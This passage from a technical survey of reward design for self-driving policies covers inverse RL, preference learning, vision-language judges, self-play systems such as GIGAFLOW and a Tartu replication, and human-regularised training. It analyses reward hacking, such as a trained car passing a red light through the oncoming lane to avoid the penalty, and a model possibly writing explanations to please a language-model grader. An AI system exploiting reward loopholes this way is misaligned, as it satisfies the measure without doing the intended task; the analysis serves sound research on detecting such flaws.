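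In the merge, a driver might act as if a 1% chance of a crash could be as high as 3%. Merging is then worth 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1.06 points, so the driver waits even though the crash penalty is only 100 points. A driver who treats the chance as 1% would also wait if the penalty were over 198 points. To tell the two drivers apart, researchers need to observe other decisions, such as whether the driver also avoids a route with a small chance of a long delay. A general aversion to risk would affect that choice, but a large crash penalty would not.

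The method inferred that the ten participants in the driving game ranged from very risk-averse to risk-neutral, and it predicted their driving better than a model that assumed they minimised expected cost. A designer may still not want to copy their attitudes to risk. If people overestimate small risks because they can't see around a corner, a car with better sensors has less reason to do so.

### Whether passengers want their own driving style

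Even a perfectly inferred reward function describes how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Participants drove in a simulator and, in a later session, rode in simulated autonomous cars whose styles ranged from defensive to aggressive. One of the styles was their own, but the researchers did not tell them.

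People tended to prefer a driving style significantly more defensive than their own. They liked the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the situation, so making the whole drive uniformly more cautious would not satisfy them.

A simulator may exaggerate the difference, because people can drive aggressively there without endangering anyone. But there are good reasons for such a difference on real roads too. For example, late braking can frighten a passenger. IRL uses only the driver's choices, so it can't detect the passenger's fright, and designers have to ask passengers about it.

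### Comparing two drives

People find it hard to give a drive a number, but they can usually say which of two drives they prefer. Learning from such answers requires a model of how reward affects the choice. The Bradley–Terry model, a common one, gives the probability of preferring drive A to drive B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. Under this model, if A has 3 more points of reward than B, people choose A 95% of the time. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the answers as well as possible. An advantage over demonstrations is that people can judge manoeuvres they couldn't perform themselves, or that nobody should perform on a real road.

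Designers can therefore show people simulated crashes, which recordings seldom contain. But if everyone prefers the drive without the crash, the collision weight again falls without limit. These preferences show that a crash is worse than a delay, but not how much worse. To set the penalty, designers need to ask about risk, such as whether people would accept an extra ten minutes per trip to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. Someone who is indifferent between the two considers a crash a million times as bad as a ten-minute delay. Such answers would determine the penalty, although people find probabilities this small hard to judge.

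Each answer contains little information, so it matters which drives the program compares. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible weights and generate pairs of drives for which either answer would rule out many of them. For each pair, they calculate

min{E[1 − P(A preferred)], E[1 − P(B preferred)]}

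over the current distribution and choose the pair with the highest value. If the program already expects 95% of answers to favour A, the value is only 0.05. If the two answers are equally likely, it is 0.5. With error-free answers, ten questions that each rule out half the possibilities could reduce 1,000 candidate sets of weights to about one.

Real answers contain errors. The formula also gives two identical drives the maximum value of 0.5, because people would choose between them at random, even though the program would learn nothing from the answer. In simulated driving, the method came close to the right weights with fewer questions than methods that picked pairs at random. Sadigh and colleagues also tried it with real users, but nobody knows their true weights, so this test can show only whether they like the resulting driving.

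### Ratings of rare situations

Since 2025, researchers have also used ratings to evaluate and train large driving models. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a dataset of 4,021 recorded drives through unusual situations, each about 20 seconds long. Raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10 for a critical moment in each drive. The rater feedback score gives a model's trajectory the same score as a rated trajectory if the two are close enough, and a lower score the farther apart they are. A model can therefore depart from the recorded driver's choice without losing points, as long as raters also liked the alternative.

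A trajectory that matches none of the rated ones still scores at least 4, so an unusual but harmless path can get the same score as one that runs over a pedestrian. If a training method such as GRPO compares a group of candidates that all score 4, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that scene.

*Poutine* (2025) describes a model trained first by imitation and then with GRPO on this score, using fewer than 500 rated scenes. The model won Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end driving with a score of 7.99. After imitation alone, it had scored 8.12 on the validation set, almost as high as the recorded human drivers, so there was evidently little room left for improvement by this measure. The two scores come from different scenes, so they do not show whether training on ratings made the driving better or worse.

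NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds ratings of what the car writes. The model looks at the camera images, generates a short explanation of what it should do and why, and then produces a trajectory. Its reward for reinforcement learning has three parts:

- A large language model grades the explanation.
- A consistency check rewards trajectories that do what the explanation describes, such as slowing down for a cyclist.
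- A trajectory term penalises distance from the recorded human path, collisions and jerk.

According to NVIDIA, this training improved the quality of the explanations by 45% and their consistency with the trajectories by 37%. A language model also graded the explanations for the 45% figure, so part of that improvement may come from learning to write what such a grader scores highly. The consistency check can't correct a wrong explanation that matches the trajectory, such as when a model overlooks a cyclist, writes that the road is clear and drives on.

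### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model relates images to text, so it can evaluate scenes that no one has rated. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to train a driving policy in CARLA. The models run only during training because they are too slow to control a car.

One of the models, CLIP, measures how similar an image is to a sentence. It compares a view of the scene from above with two fixed sentences:

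R_static = 0.5 · sim(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 · sim(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road").

A second reward covers people and animals. When an object detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or one of several kinds of animal in the front camera image, a larger model describes the danger from the last few images, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the camera image with this description and with the sentence about a clear road. The detector ignores cars, so the fixed sentences have to cover them.

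The program adds the two rewards and rescales the sum to a safety score S between 0 and 1. This score sets the car's target speed:

f_speed = 1 − |v − S · v_max| / v_max.

The final reward at each step is the product of f_speed and factors for lane position, direction and stability, each also between 0 and 1. A collision gives a large negative reward instead.

The judge's score therefore sets the car's target speed, and a wrong score changes which speed earns the most. If S is wrongly 0.2 on a clear road and the other factors are 1, a stationary car earns 0.8 per step and a car at full speed earns 0.2. If S is wrongly 1 when a child is running into the road, a stationary car earns 0 and a car at full speed earns 1. Even when the scores are correct, a car that matches its target speed earns 1 per step whether the scene is safe or dangerous, so the reward gives it no incentive to avoid danger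 as long as it slows down. It could earn full reward by waiting in front of a scene with a safety score of 0, much like the agent that stood still at red lights, until the simulator ended the drive after 90 seconds.

Small changes in similarity have large effects on the target speed. Huang, Sheng and colleagues give −0.1 and 0.2 as example limits for rescaling. With these limits, a change of 0.03 in the combined reward changes the target speed by a tenth of the maximum speed.

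One of their experiments suggests how a noisy judge affects the driving policy. When the larger model described every image instead of only those with a detected hazard, it produced warnings such as "a vehicle might suddenly appear" on an empty road. The policy's success rate on test routes fell from 57% to 30%, and its collisions per drive rose from 0.2 to 0.5. The extra work also delayed the rewards, so false warnings may account for only part of the decline. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter version lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%. Each variant had only one training run.

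In another experiment, the agent received the safety judgement directly, without the target speed and the other driving terms. Its success rate fell to 40%, and its average collision speed was 9.5 km/h instead of 1.8. Huang, Sheng and colleagues explain that the agent could score well by standing almost still. That doesn't fit its average speed of 14.0 km/h, which was nearly the same as the full system's 14.5.

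On routes in the training town, the full system did better than the 11 others compared. It completed 57% of its drives, compared with 50% for the best hand-written reward. With ten routes and three trained policies, the difference is about two drives in thirty. In four unfamiliar towns, the full system completed only 6%, compared with 14% for ChatScene-PPO, a hand-written reward for smooth driving. The full system's collisions there were slower, at about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h.

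### Training with a collision penalty of zero

Huang, Sheng and colleagues also claim that their agent learns to drive safely from the models' judgements alone. To test this, they set the collision penalty to zero. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist no longer had any direct consequence, but hitting a car still ended the drive.

Ending the drive is itself a deterrent, because the car forfeits up to 1 point for every later step. The collision rate with cars therefore can't isolate the effect of the judgements. Collisions with pedestrians and riders are a better test of that effect.

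| System, trained without a collision penalty | Recent training drives with a pedestrian or rider hit | Such collisions over all of training | Distance per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 27% | 476 | 865 m |
| VLM-RL, an earlier system with only fixed sentences | 34% | 608 | 1,024 m |
| ChatScene-PPO, without a vision-language model | 33% | 556 | 1,390 m |

The DriveVLM-RL agent had the fewest of these collisions, but it still hit someone in more than a quarter of its most recent drives. ChatScene-PPO drove about 60% farther per drive, so it had more opportunities to hit people. Relative to distance, its share of drives with such a collision was lower than DriveVLM-RL's. The number of collisions varied widely between the three training runs of DriveVLM-RL, with a standard deviation of 176.

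On the test routes, the agent trained without a penalty completed 50% of its drives and had 0.2 collisions per drive, the same rate as with the penalty. It collided at an average of 0.7 km/h, compared with 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL, which suggests that the agent had usually braked. The 0.7 km/h average is based on about six collisions. Training the same agent with the same rules for ending a drive but a constant safety score would test the claim more directly, but none of the three systems was trained this way.

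All of this driving took place in simulation. Huang, Sheng and colleagues also calculated their reward for a recording of a real car passing an obstacle. The reward fell as the car approached the obstacle and rose again afterwards, as intended, but the policy did not control the car.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function as program code. Revolve, a 2025 method, has the model write several such functions and trains a policy on each. People then watch the resulting drives in pairs and choose the better drive in each pair. The language model modifies and combines the most successful functions, and the cycle repeats. A variant, Revolve-auto, replaces the human choices with an automatic score. The method still tunes the reward by trial and error, but a program does most of the tuning.

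Huang, Sheng and colleagues took the best reward functions from this earlier work and used them to train new agents in their own traffic, on streets full of pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. Both agents completed 40% of their test drives and averaged 0.6 collisions per drive, so the functions did not transfer well. The result is weaker evidence about the method, because the language model could not revise its code for the new traffic.

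In training, Revolve-auto's agent had 0.8 collisions per kilometre, the lowest figure in the comparison, while DriveVLM-RL had 1.6. Revolve-auto looks worse when collisions are counted per drive, with 93% of its drives ending in one, compared with 19% for DriveVLM-RL. But a drive ends only when the car crashes, gets stuck, leaves its lane or covers 3 km, so an agent that rarely gets stuck or leaves its lane will often end a drive by crashing. DriveVLM-RL's figure of 1.6 is hard to reconcile with its other results, since 0.19 collisions in an average drive of 1.35 km would be only 0.14 per kilometre.

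Designers can inspect reward code before training. They can calculate the returns of a crash and a parked car, as Knox and colleagues did for hand-written rewards, and reject a function that ranks the crash higher. To test a vision-language judge, they would have to collect images of many crashes and near misses and check the score of each.

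## Loopholes and missing terms in rewards for self-play

Calculating returns before training reveals only the problems that designers think of. Others appear when they watch the trained agent and see it drive around a red light or past a waiting pedestrian. Such behaviour can have three causes:

- With a loophole, the bad drive earns more than a good one, so training worked and the reward function is at fault.
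- With a missing term, no part of the reward function depends on the behaviour, so the bad drive and the good one earn about the same.
- With poor optimisation, the good drive would earn more, but training did not find it.

### Correcting a drive and comparing the returns

Knox and colleagues propose a test for loopholes that also helps to separate the three. Designers take the drive they observed, change it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculate the return of both versions. If τ is the observed drive and τ′ the corrected one, the difference is

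Δ = G(τ) − G(τ′).

A positive Δ indicates a loophole, a Δ near zero indicates a missing term, and a negative Δ indicates poor optimisation. Δ is positive for an agent that drives in circles to collect progress rewards, because removing a lap lowers the return. Δ is negative for the agent that waited through green lights, because it would have earned more by driving on without a crash.

One lucky drive can mislead designers. Suppose that, compared with staying behind, overtaking before a blind bend gains 0.5 points four times in five but leads to a crash and loses 4 points the other time. If designers examine a successful attempt, Δ is +0.5 and they conclude that they have found a loophole. But overtaking loses 0.4 points on average, so the agent has learned badly. Designers should therefore simulate both versions many times and compare the averages.

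Missing terms also rarely give a Δ of exactly zero, because good behaviour usually takes time. If an agent earns 0.05 points per second of driving and a stop for a pedestrian takes three seconds, Δ is 0.15. The whole difference comes from the delay, even though it looks like a small loophole. To recognise a missing term, designers have to check whether any part of the reward would change if the stop took no time.

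GIGAFLOW is a clear case of poor optimisation, because more training was enough to solve the problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested its policy at several stages of training on a highway where an accident blocked all lanes but one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge. After 100 billion, every car got through without incident.

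### Random reward weights in GIGAFLOW

In GIGAFLOW, developed by researchers at Apple, one network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each simulated world holds up to 150 of these agents, and 38,400 worlds run at once on variants of eight maps. Each agent earns reward for reaching its goals, staying centred in its lane and travelling in the right direction. It loses reward for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and strong acceleration or jerk.

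The weights on these terms differ from agent to agent. The training program draws a set of weights w at random for each one and gives it to the network along with the agent's observations o. The network therefore learns a policy π(a | o, w) that maximises

J(π) = E_w[ E[ Σ γᵗ w · f(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ],

where f contains the unweighted reward terms.

Giving agents different reward weights produces varied traffic because the best action depends on the weights. In Sisask and colleagues' version of the reward, a car earns 0.25 points about every five seconds and loses between 0 and 1 point for crossing a red light's stop line. A car that waits ten seconds misses out on about 0.5 points. Ignoring the risk of a collision, the half of the agents whose penalty is below 0.5 therefore get more reward by running the light. If the light will change in five seconds, only a quarter of them do.

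Each agent sees its own reward weights but not those of the others, so it can't know whether an approaching car will stop. It has to cope with all of GIGAFLOW's traffic, which contains cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights, and a few who are willing to drive against the flow. Designers can choose a trained agent's driving style by setting its reward weights, without retraining the network.

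Sisask and colleagues checked in their own simulator whether random weights change behaviour. Pairs of cars whose collision coefficients were both below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a coefficient below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs include such a car. The weight on leaving the road had a more limited effect. Cars with a coefficient below 0.25 hit the road border more often, but above 0.25 a larger penalty made no difference, so a wide range of weights can produce much less variety in behaviour than it seems to.

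Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training, and it beat the best specialised systems on all three. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, of which they attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two to other vehicles running red lights. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and they judged five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault. These are the developers' own judgements, but they published videos of all the reported infractions.

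At such low collision rates, errors in the simulator can outnumber errors in driving. Most of the remaining times GIGAFLOW cars left the road involved gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide. As the policy improved, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly had to watch videos of crashes to separate such bugs from bad decisions.

### The attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for eventual use in their city. They trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes and placed 32 agents at a time in areas of 200 × 200 m. Their reward has the following main terms, most of them with random weights.

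| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road border | Penalty that grows with speed |
| Crossing a stop line while the light is red | 0 to −1 |
| Accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s² | 0 to −0.01 per step |
| Driving against the lane direction | Up to −0.025 per step |
| Driving off the preferred line within the lane | Up to about −0.0025 per metre and step |
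| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | 0.00025 per step |
| Crossing the line at a stop or yield sign | 0 |

They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The simpler network, called Deep Sets, trained on 630 years of driving and the other, a Transformer, on 57 years, compared with 9,500 years for GIGAFLOW's. They set the penalty weights to their maximum for the tests.

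| CARLA driving score | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer had about as few collisions with other road users as GIGAFLOW, so such collisions do not explain the gap. On the Leaderboard routes, it completed 84% of the distance on average, but its infractions, many at red lights and stop signs, multiplied its score by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.95 for GIGAFLOW.

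Some of the Transformer's failures are probably due to poor optimisation. In CARLA, it sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn, even though it had room to finish and would have earned more waypoints by doing so. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were too unlike anything in the Tartu map. In Waymax, the car sometimes steered away from the road edge so sharply that its rear hit the edge, which the reward penalises. More varied training could help with both problems without any change to the reward.

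### Around the red light

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 18 of them (16%), the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane to pass the red light and continue through the junction. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, so a car in the oncoming lane never touches it.

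The reward weights show why the detour earns a higher reward than waiting. Suppose the light stays red for ten more seconds and the detour puts the car in the oncoming lane for one second. With the maximum weights, and ignoring collision risk and the smallest terms, the options compare as follows.

| What the car does | Loss compared with a green light |
|---|---|
| Crosses the red line | 1.00 |
| Waits in its lane | 0.50 |
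| Uses the oncoming lane | 0.25 |

The corrected drive, in which the car waits, earns less than the observed one, so this is a loophole. The table assumes that the simulator compares the car's direction with the oncoming lane's. Half the agents in training have a direction weight of at most a tenth of the maximum, so the same detour lowers their reward by 0.025 points or less. These agents earn more by taking the detour than by waiting even half a second.

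More training would not close this loophole, and a better learner might find it more reliably. Yet GIGAFLOW had hardly any red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe it models traffic lights and their penalties in much the same way as they do. They don't explain the different result, but GIGAFLOW trained for much longer and on CARLA's own maps, and either may have contributed.

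The other 84% of the violations probably come from the mismatch described earlier between the training rule and CARLA's rule for a light that changes as the car enters the junction. The car would earn no extra training reward by stopping earlier. It has done what its designers asked, but the reward lacks a term needed to match CARLA's rule.

### Stop signs, right of way and pedestrians

The Tartu reward has no penalty for crossing the line at a stop sign. Sisask and colleagues left it out because the map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in the city, and they did not want the car to stop where it only has to yield. They also found conflicting statements in the GIGAFLOW paper about how its reward treats these lines.

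In CARLA, they watched 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to.
- In 24%, it yielded to another vehicle but stopped before or beyond the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

CARLA counts all of these equally, but by the designers' standard, the 62% are cases of correct driving at a yield sign and about 16 are serious failures.

Sisask and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned right of way in 63 scenarios where one car approaches on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. Both cars would arrive at the same moment if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenarios. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the result changed in only one scenario. The policy had learned to settle which car goes first, but it seems to do so without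 using the right-of-way rule.

When one of two cars has to wait, it loses a few seconds of progress and the other loses nothing. Their combined reward is almost the same whichever car waits, so the agents can settle on any convention that avoids a crash.

The car's behaviour towards pedestrians showed a similar gap. It stopped for a person waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the person walked across without waiting, it yielded in 85%, usually by passing behind them. A collision penalty gives the car a reason to avoid someone already crossing, but not to stop for someone standing at the kerb, who will not be hit if the car drives on. In training, pedestrians followed fixed paths and never waited for a car to let them go.

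Some traffic rules do not need their own reward term. In 128 scenarios, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and in 127 of them it changed lanes before turning. Turning from the wrong lane means cutting across other vehicles, which the collision penalty already discourages. However, the reward did not specify when to change lanes, and the car often did so only one to three seconds before a left turn.

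### Why yielding is hard to write down

Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer and adding reward terms for the rules that did not emerge. One term would penalise driving past pedestrians waiting to cross, and another would penalise driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car used to enter. With an extra penalty of 1 point, the detour in the example above would lose the car 1.25 points instead of 0.25, much more than it would lose by waiting. The red-light term would have to exempt cars that entered on green, or it would penalise them for finishing their turn.

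Sisask and colleagues have no such proposal for yielding, because they have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line. A rule that penalises the car on the side road whenever a car on the main road brakes would wrongly penalise it when that driver is braking for a bend or a pedestrian. A rule based on the gap between the two cars would wrongly penalise pulling out when the other car is about to turn off. A correct judgement depends on what the driver on the main road would have done if the side road had been empty. They therefore suggest learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

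### Relying on copies to cooperate

Even a reward function without loopholes can produce a dangerous driver if the traffic in training is too cooperative. In self-play, the other cars are copies of the agent and learn to accommodate its habits, which is called co-adaptation. In the merge discussed earlier, cutting in gains 2 points if the other driver brakes and loses 100 if they don't. If the copies fail to brake once in 1,000 merges, cutting in gains 1.9 points on average. If real drivers fail to brake in 5% of merges, cutting in loses 3.1 points on average. The agent can't learn this in training because it never meets real drivers.

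*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well on average against a weaker one. Driving lacks this guarantee because both drivers can lose, for example when they follow different conventions.

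The Tartu policy showed signs of this problem in CARLA. It would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. The policy's car and the approaching car would both brake in time, but then neither would move. CARLA's scripted cars do not back up or steer aside to end a standoff. In Waymax, 11% of the 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined happened when the policy entered another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. They conclude that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate.

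Co-adaptation also affects how to interpret GIGAFLOW's average of 3 million km between incidents. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every car's reward weights to favour safety and reduced the random disturbances in how the cars moved, so the policy was driving among careful copies of itself. By comparison, American drivers, who share the road with strangers, average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

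### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured co-adaptation directly by changing the traffic around a trained policy. They selected the 1,000 most interactive scenarios from the Waymo validation data, such as merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns. They trained the policy by self-play for 100 billion steps, about 300 years of driving, using a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They compared it with PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparisons.

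| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goal reached | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 97% | 0.9% | 31% |
| "Aggressive" agents | 0.9% | 96% | 0.6% | 35% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 4.0% | 80% | 1.7% | 25% |
| SMART, a model that imitates people | 4.6% | 82% | 1.0% | 31% |
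| "Cautious" agents | 5.9% | 76% | 1.0% | 17% |
| Replayed human driving | 21.2% | 64% | 3.1% | 21% |

The self-play policy had eight times as many at-fault collisions in unfamiliar IDM traffic as among its copies, while PDM-Closed had about twice as many, so the IDM traffic is only somewhat harder in itself. However, PDM-Closed seldom reached its goal, which gave it fewer chances to collide. The figure for replayed traffic overstates the danger because recorded cars can't react.

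Cautious traffic caused more collisions than aggressive traffic. Both types of agent come from a second network, which Distelzweig and colleagues trained with random reward weights. The aggressive agents have no comfort penalty and only a small collision penalty, much like the simple reward, so they probably drive more like the copies of itself that the policy trained with. The cautious agents hesitate where a copy would have gone.

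Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy on a complex reward with terms for comfort, lane position, direction and speed. This reward raised the fixed collision penalty from 0.5 to 3 points and kept the same small additional penalty for speed. The policy also collided rarely with copies of a self-play policy and much more often with IDM cars, and the gap was even larger than with the simple reward. Collisions with IDM cars did not fall steadily during training with either reward.

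Extra reward terms can still matter for other aspects of driving, such as comfort. The simple reward has no comfort term, and the policy with that reward unsurprisingly scored below 30 out of 100 for comfort in every type of traffic, while PDM-Closed scored between 84 and 91. The policy's high collision rate in IDM traffic has a different cause, since the reward already penalises collisions.

Designers can detect co-adaptation by comparing the rewards for an observed drive and a corrected one, both among copies of the policy and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Cutting in earns more than waiting among the copies but less among the IDM cars. The IDM result alone would suggest poor optimisation, but further training with the same copies only reinforces the habit of cutting in, so designers need to change the traffic.

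Random reward weights are one way to do that. Distelzweig and colleagues find GIGAFLOW's results with them compelling but object that the method needs enormous amounts of training and that designers still have to choose the ranges of the weights. The Tartu policy also trained with random weights and still depended on cooperation, so the weights alone were not enough at its much smaller scale. GIGAFLOW also used far more training, so comparing the two policies can't separate the effect of the random weights from that of the extra training.

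Choosing the weights for a particular driving style afterwards is not straightforward either. When Distelzweig and colleagues placed their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers among IDM cars, the aggressive driver collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can cause collisions.

The paper proposes a hybrid planner as a remedy. PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. Otherwise, the hybrid planner simulates the learned policy's eight most probable actions for one second and takes the best one. In IDM traffic, this reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the car reached its goal in 67% of scenarios instead of 80%. In replayed traffic, the collision rate was still 14.6%.

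### TerraZero and DriveZero

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward similar to GIGAFLOW's but adds scripted road users to self-play. The agents share the road with IDM cars, cars driven by a planner like PDM-Closed, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. One purpose is to stop the agents from adapting only to copies of themselves.

TerraZero also has a stop-sign rule, which the Tartu reward lacks. A car loses reward if it crosses the line before staying below a certain speed for a randomly chosen time. The rule does not require yielding, so a car can wait for the required time and then pull out in front of someone with right of way without breaking it. For red lights, the program checks whether the car's path crosses the stop line. If that line spans only the entering lane, as in the Tartu simulator, the same detour remains possible, although TerraZero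 also penalises driving against the lane direction.

On the standard nuPlan test in reactive traffic, TerraZero scored 94.2 and GIGAFLOW 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, TerraZero had a much larger lead over the self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues, scoring 70.9 to its 42.1. Wu and colleagues credit the varied training scenes, and they note that the test scenes resemble those the policy had practised. Both tests use IDM traffic, which was also part of the training, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar drivers. The scores also can't show whether the policy goes around red lights, because nuPlan does not score that.

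The reward in *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the car maker Xiaomi, is closer to CaRL's multiplicative design:

r = h + (1 − d)(g + (1/110) ∏ q).

Here h is a penalty for serious events such as collisions, which end the drive and set d to 1. The term g is a bonus for reaching the goal, and the product combines six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance with rules, and comfort. Perfect scores over a full drive of 110 steps earn 1 point. Unlike CaRL's reward, this one does not multiply the scores by progress, so most of the incentive to move has to come from the goal bonus.

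By default, Xiaomi's team trains only one car at a time, in traffic that consists mainly of IDM cars. This prevents the policy from relying on copies of itself, but it can still learn to rely on the predictable IDM cars. For real roads, the team switches to a version with self-play, because scripted and replayed cars do not respond as people do. The team attributes the small benefit of self-play on nuPlan to the IDM traffic in the test.

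The car itself runs a second network, which takes only camera images as input and learns to copy the trajectories of the first. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains a camera-based policy to imitate one trained by self-play. Such a network can learn to exploit a loophole in the reward by copying its teacher, even though it never receives the reward. To remove the behaviour, designers have to correct the teacher or the examples it provides.

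## Keeping a reward-trained driver close to human driving

Sisask and colleagues found no general reward term for yielding, and GIGAFLOW needed hand-tuned weights to produce natural driving. Designers can instead leave conventions like yielding out of the reward. They reward the agent for arriving safely, record some human driving, and penalise the agent during training for deviating from it. The recordings only narrow the choice among the many ways of driving that earn a high return, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would turn them into a reward function.

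### Imitation with a safety reward

An early large-scale version came from Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy π to maximise

E[Σ γᵗR] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first average covers simulated drives and the second covers recorded pairs of state s and human action a. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward R deals only with safety:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(e − 1, −2, 0).

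Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is inside the road edge, negative if it is beyond the edge. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car that passes 0.4 m from a parked van loses 0.6 points per step. A car that stands still in the middle of an empty road gets 0, the highest possible reward, so only the imitation term trains it to move.

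The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second pieces. A classifier estimated how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in each piece. The policies in the following table were trained on the hardest 10% of the pieces. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to the human, all scenes |
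|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL, which practises imitation in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it had no such advantage, and it covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to fail. In a separate experiment, a small progress reward made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

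The other road users repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for the combined method, another vehicle ran into the car after the car had left its recorded path. They acknowledge this limitation and that they chose the balance between imitation and reward by trial and error.

### The KL penalty

Waymo's imitation term applies only to recorded states, so in an unfamiliar situation the policy relies mainly on the reward. A KL penalty extends the human influence to every situation the agent gets into. Designers first train a reference policy τ by behavioural cloning and freeze it. During reinforcement learning, they compare its action probabilities with the agent's for each observation o that the agent encounters, and maximise

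E[Σ γᵗr] − λ E[D(τ‖π)], where D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a | o) ln(τ(a | o) / π(a | o)).

Suppose a car at a junction can pull out into a short gap or wait. Pulling out earns 0.1 points more on average, because the car arrives sooner. The reference policy, like the drivers it copies, pulls out 10% of the time. If the agent raised this probability from 10% to 90%, it would gain 0.08 points and D would rise from 0 to 1.76. The gain would exceed the penalty λD only if λ were below about 0.045. The agent can also choose a probability in between, and the best one depends on λ and on the order of the two policies in the formula.

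| Weight λ | Pulls out, with D(τ‖π) | Pulls out, with D(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 59% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |

The reward is the same in every row, but the agent goes from nearly always taking the gap to nearly always waiting. In real training, λ is harder to interpret because PPO implementations often rescale the advantages before adding the penalty.

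The order matters most for actions that one policy takes and the other doesn't. D(τ‖π) weights each action by how often the reference takes it, so it penalises the agent for abandoning human behaviour. If the reference pulls out 10% of the time and the agent never does, D(τ‖π) is infinite, while D(π‖τ) is only 0.11. The values swap if the agent gives 10% probability to something the reference never does, such as reversing through the junction. Using D(τ‖π) therefore makes the agent keep some probability on everything the reference does, including its mistakes, while D(π‖τ) lets it drop human habits but strongly discourages actions the reference never takes.

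### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) added D(τ‖π) to PPO in self-play in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They cloned the reference policy τ from 200 Waymo scenarios, or 30 minutes of driving. The reward was 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. There was no collision penalty, but the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road, so that car could no longer earn the reward for arriving.

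They then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios, controlling one vehicle at a time among replayed human traffic.

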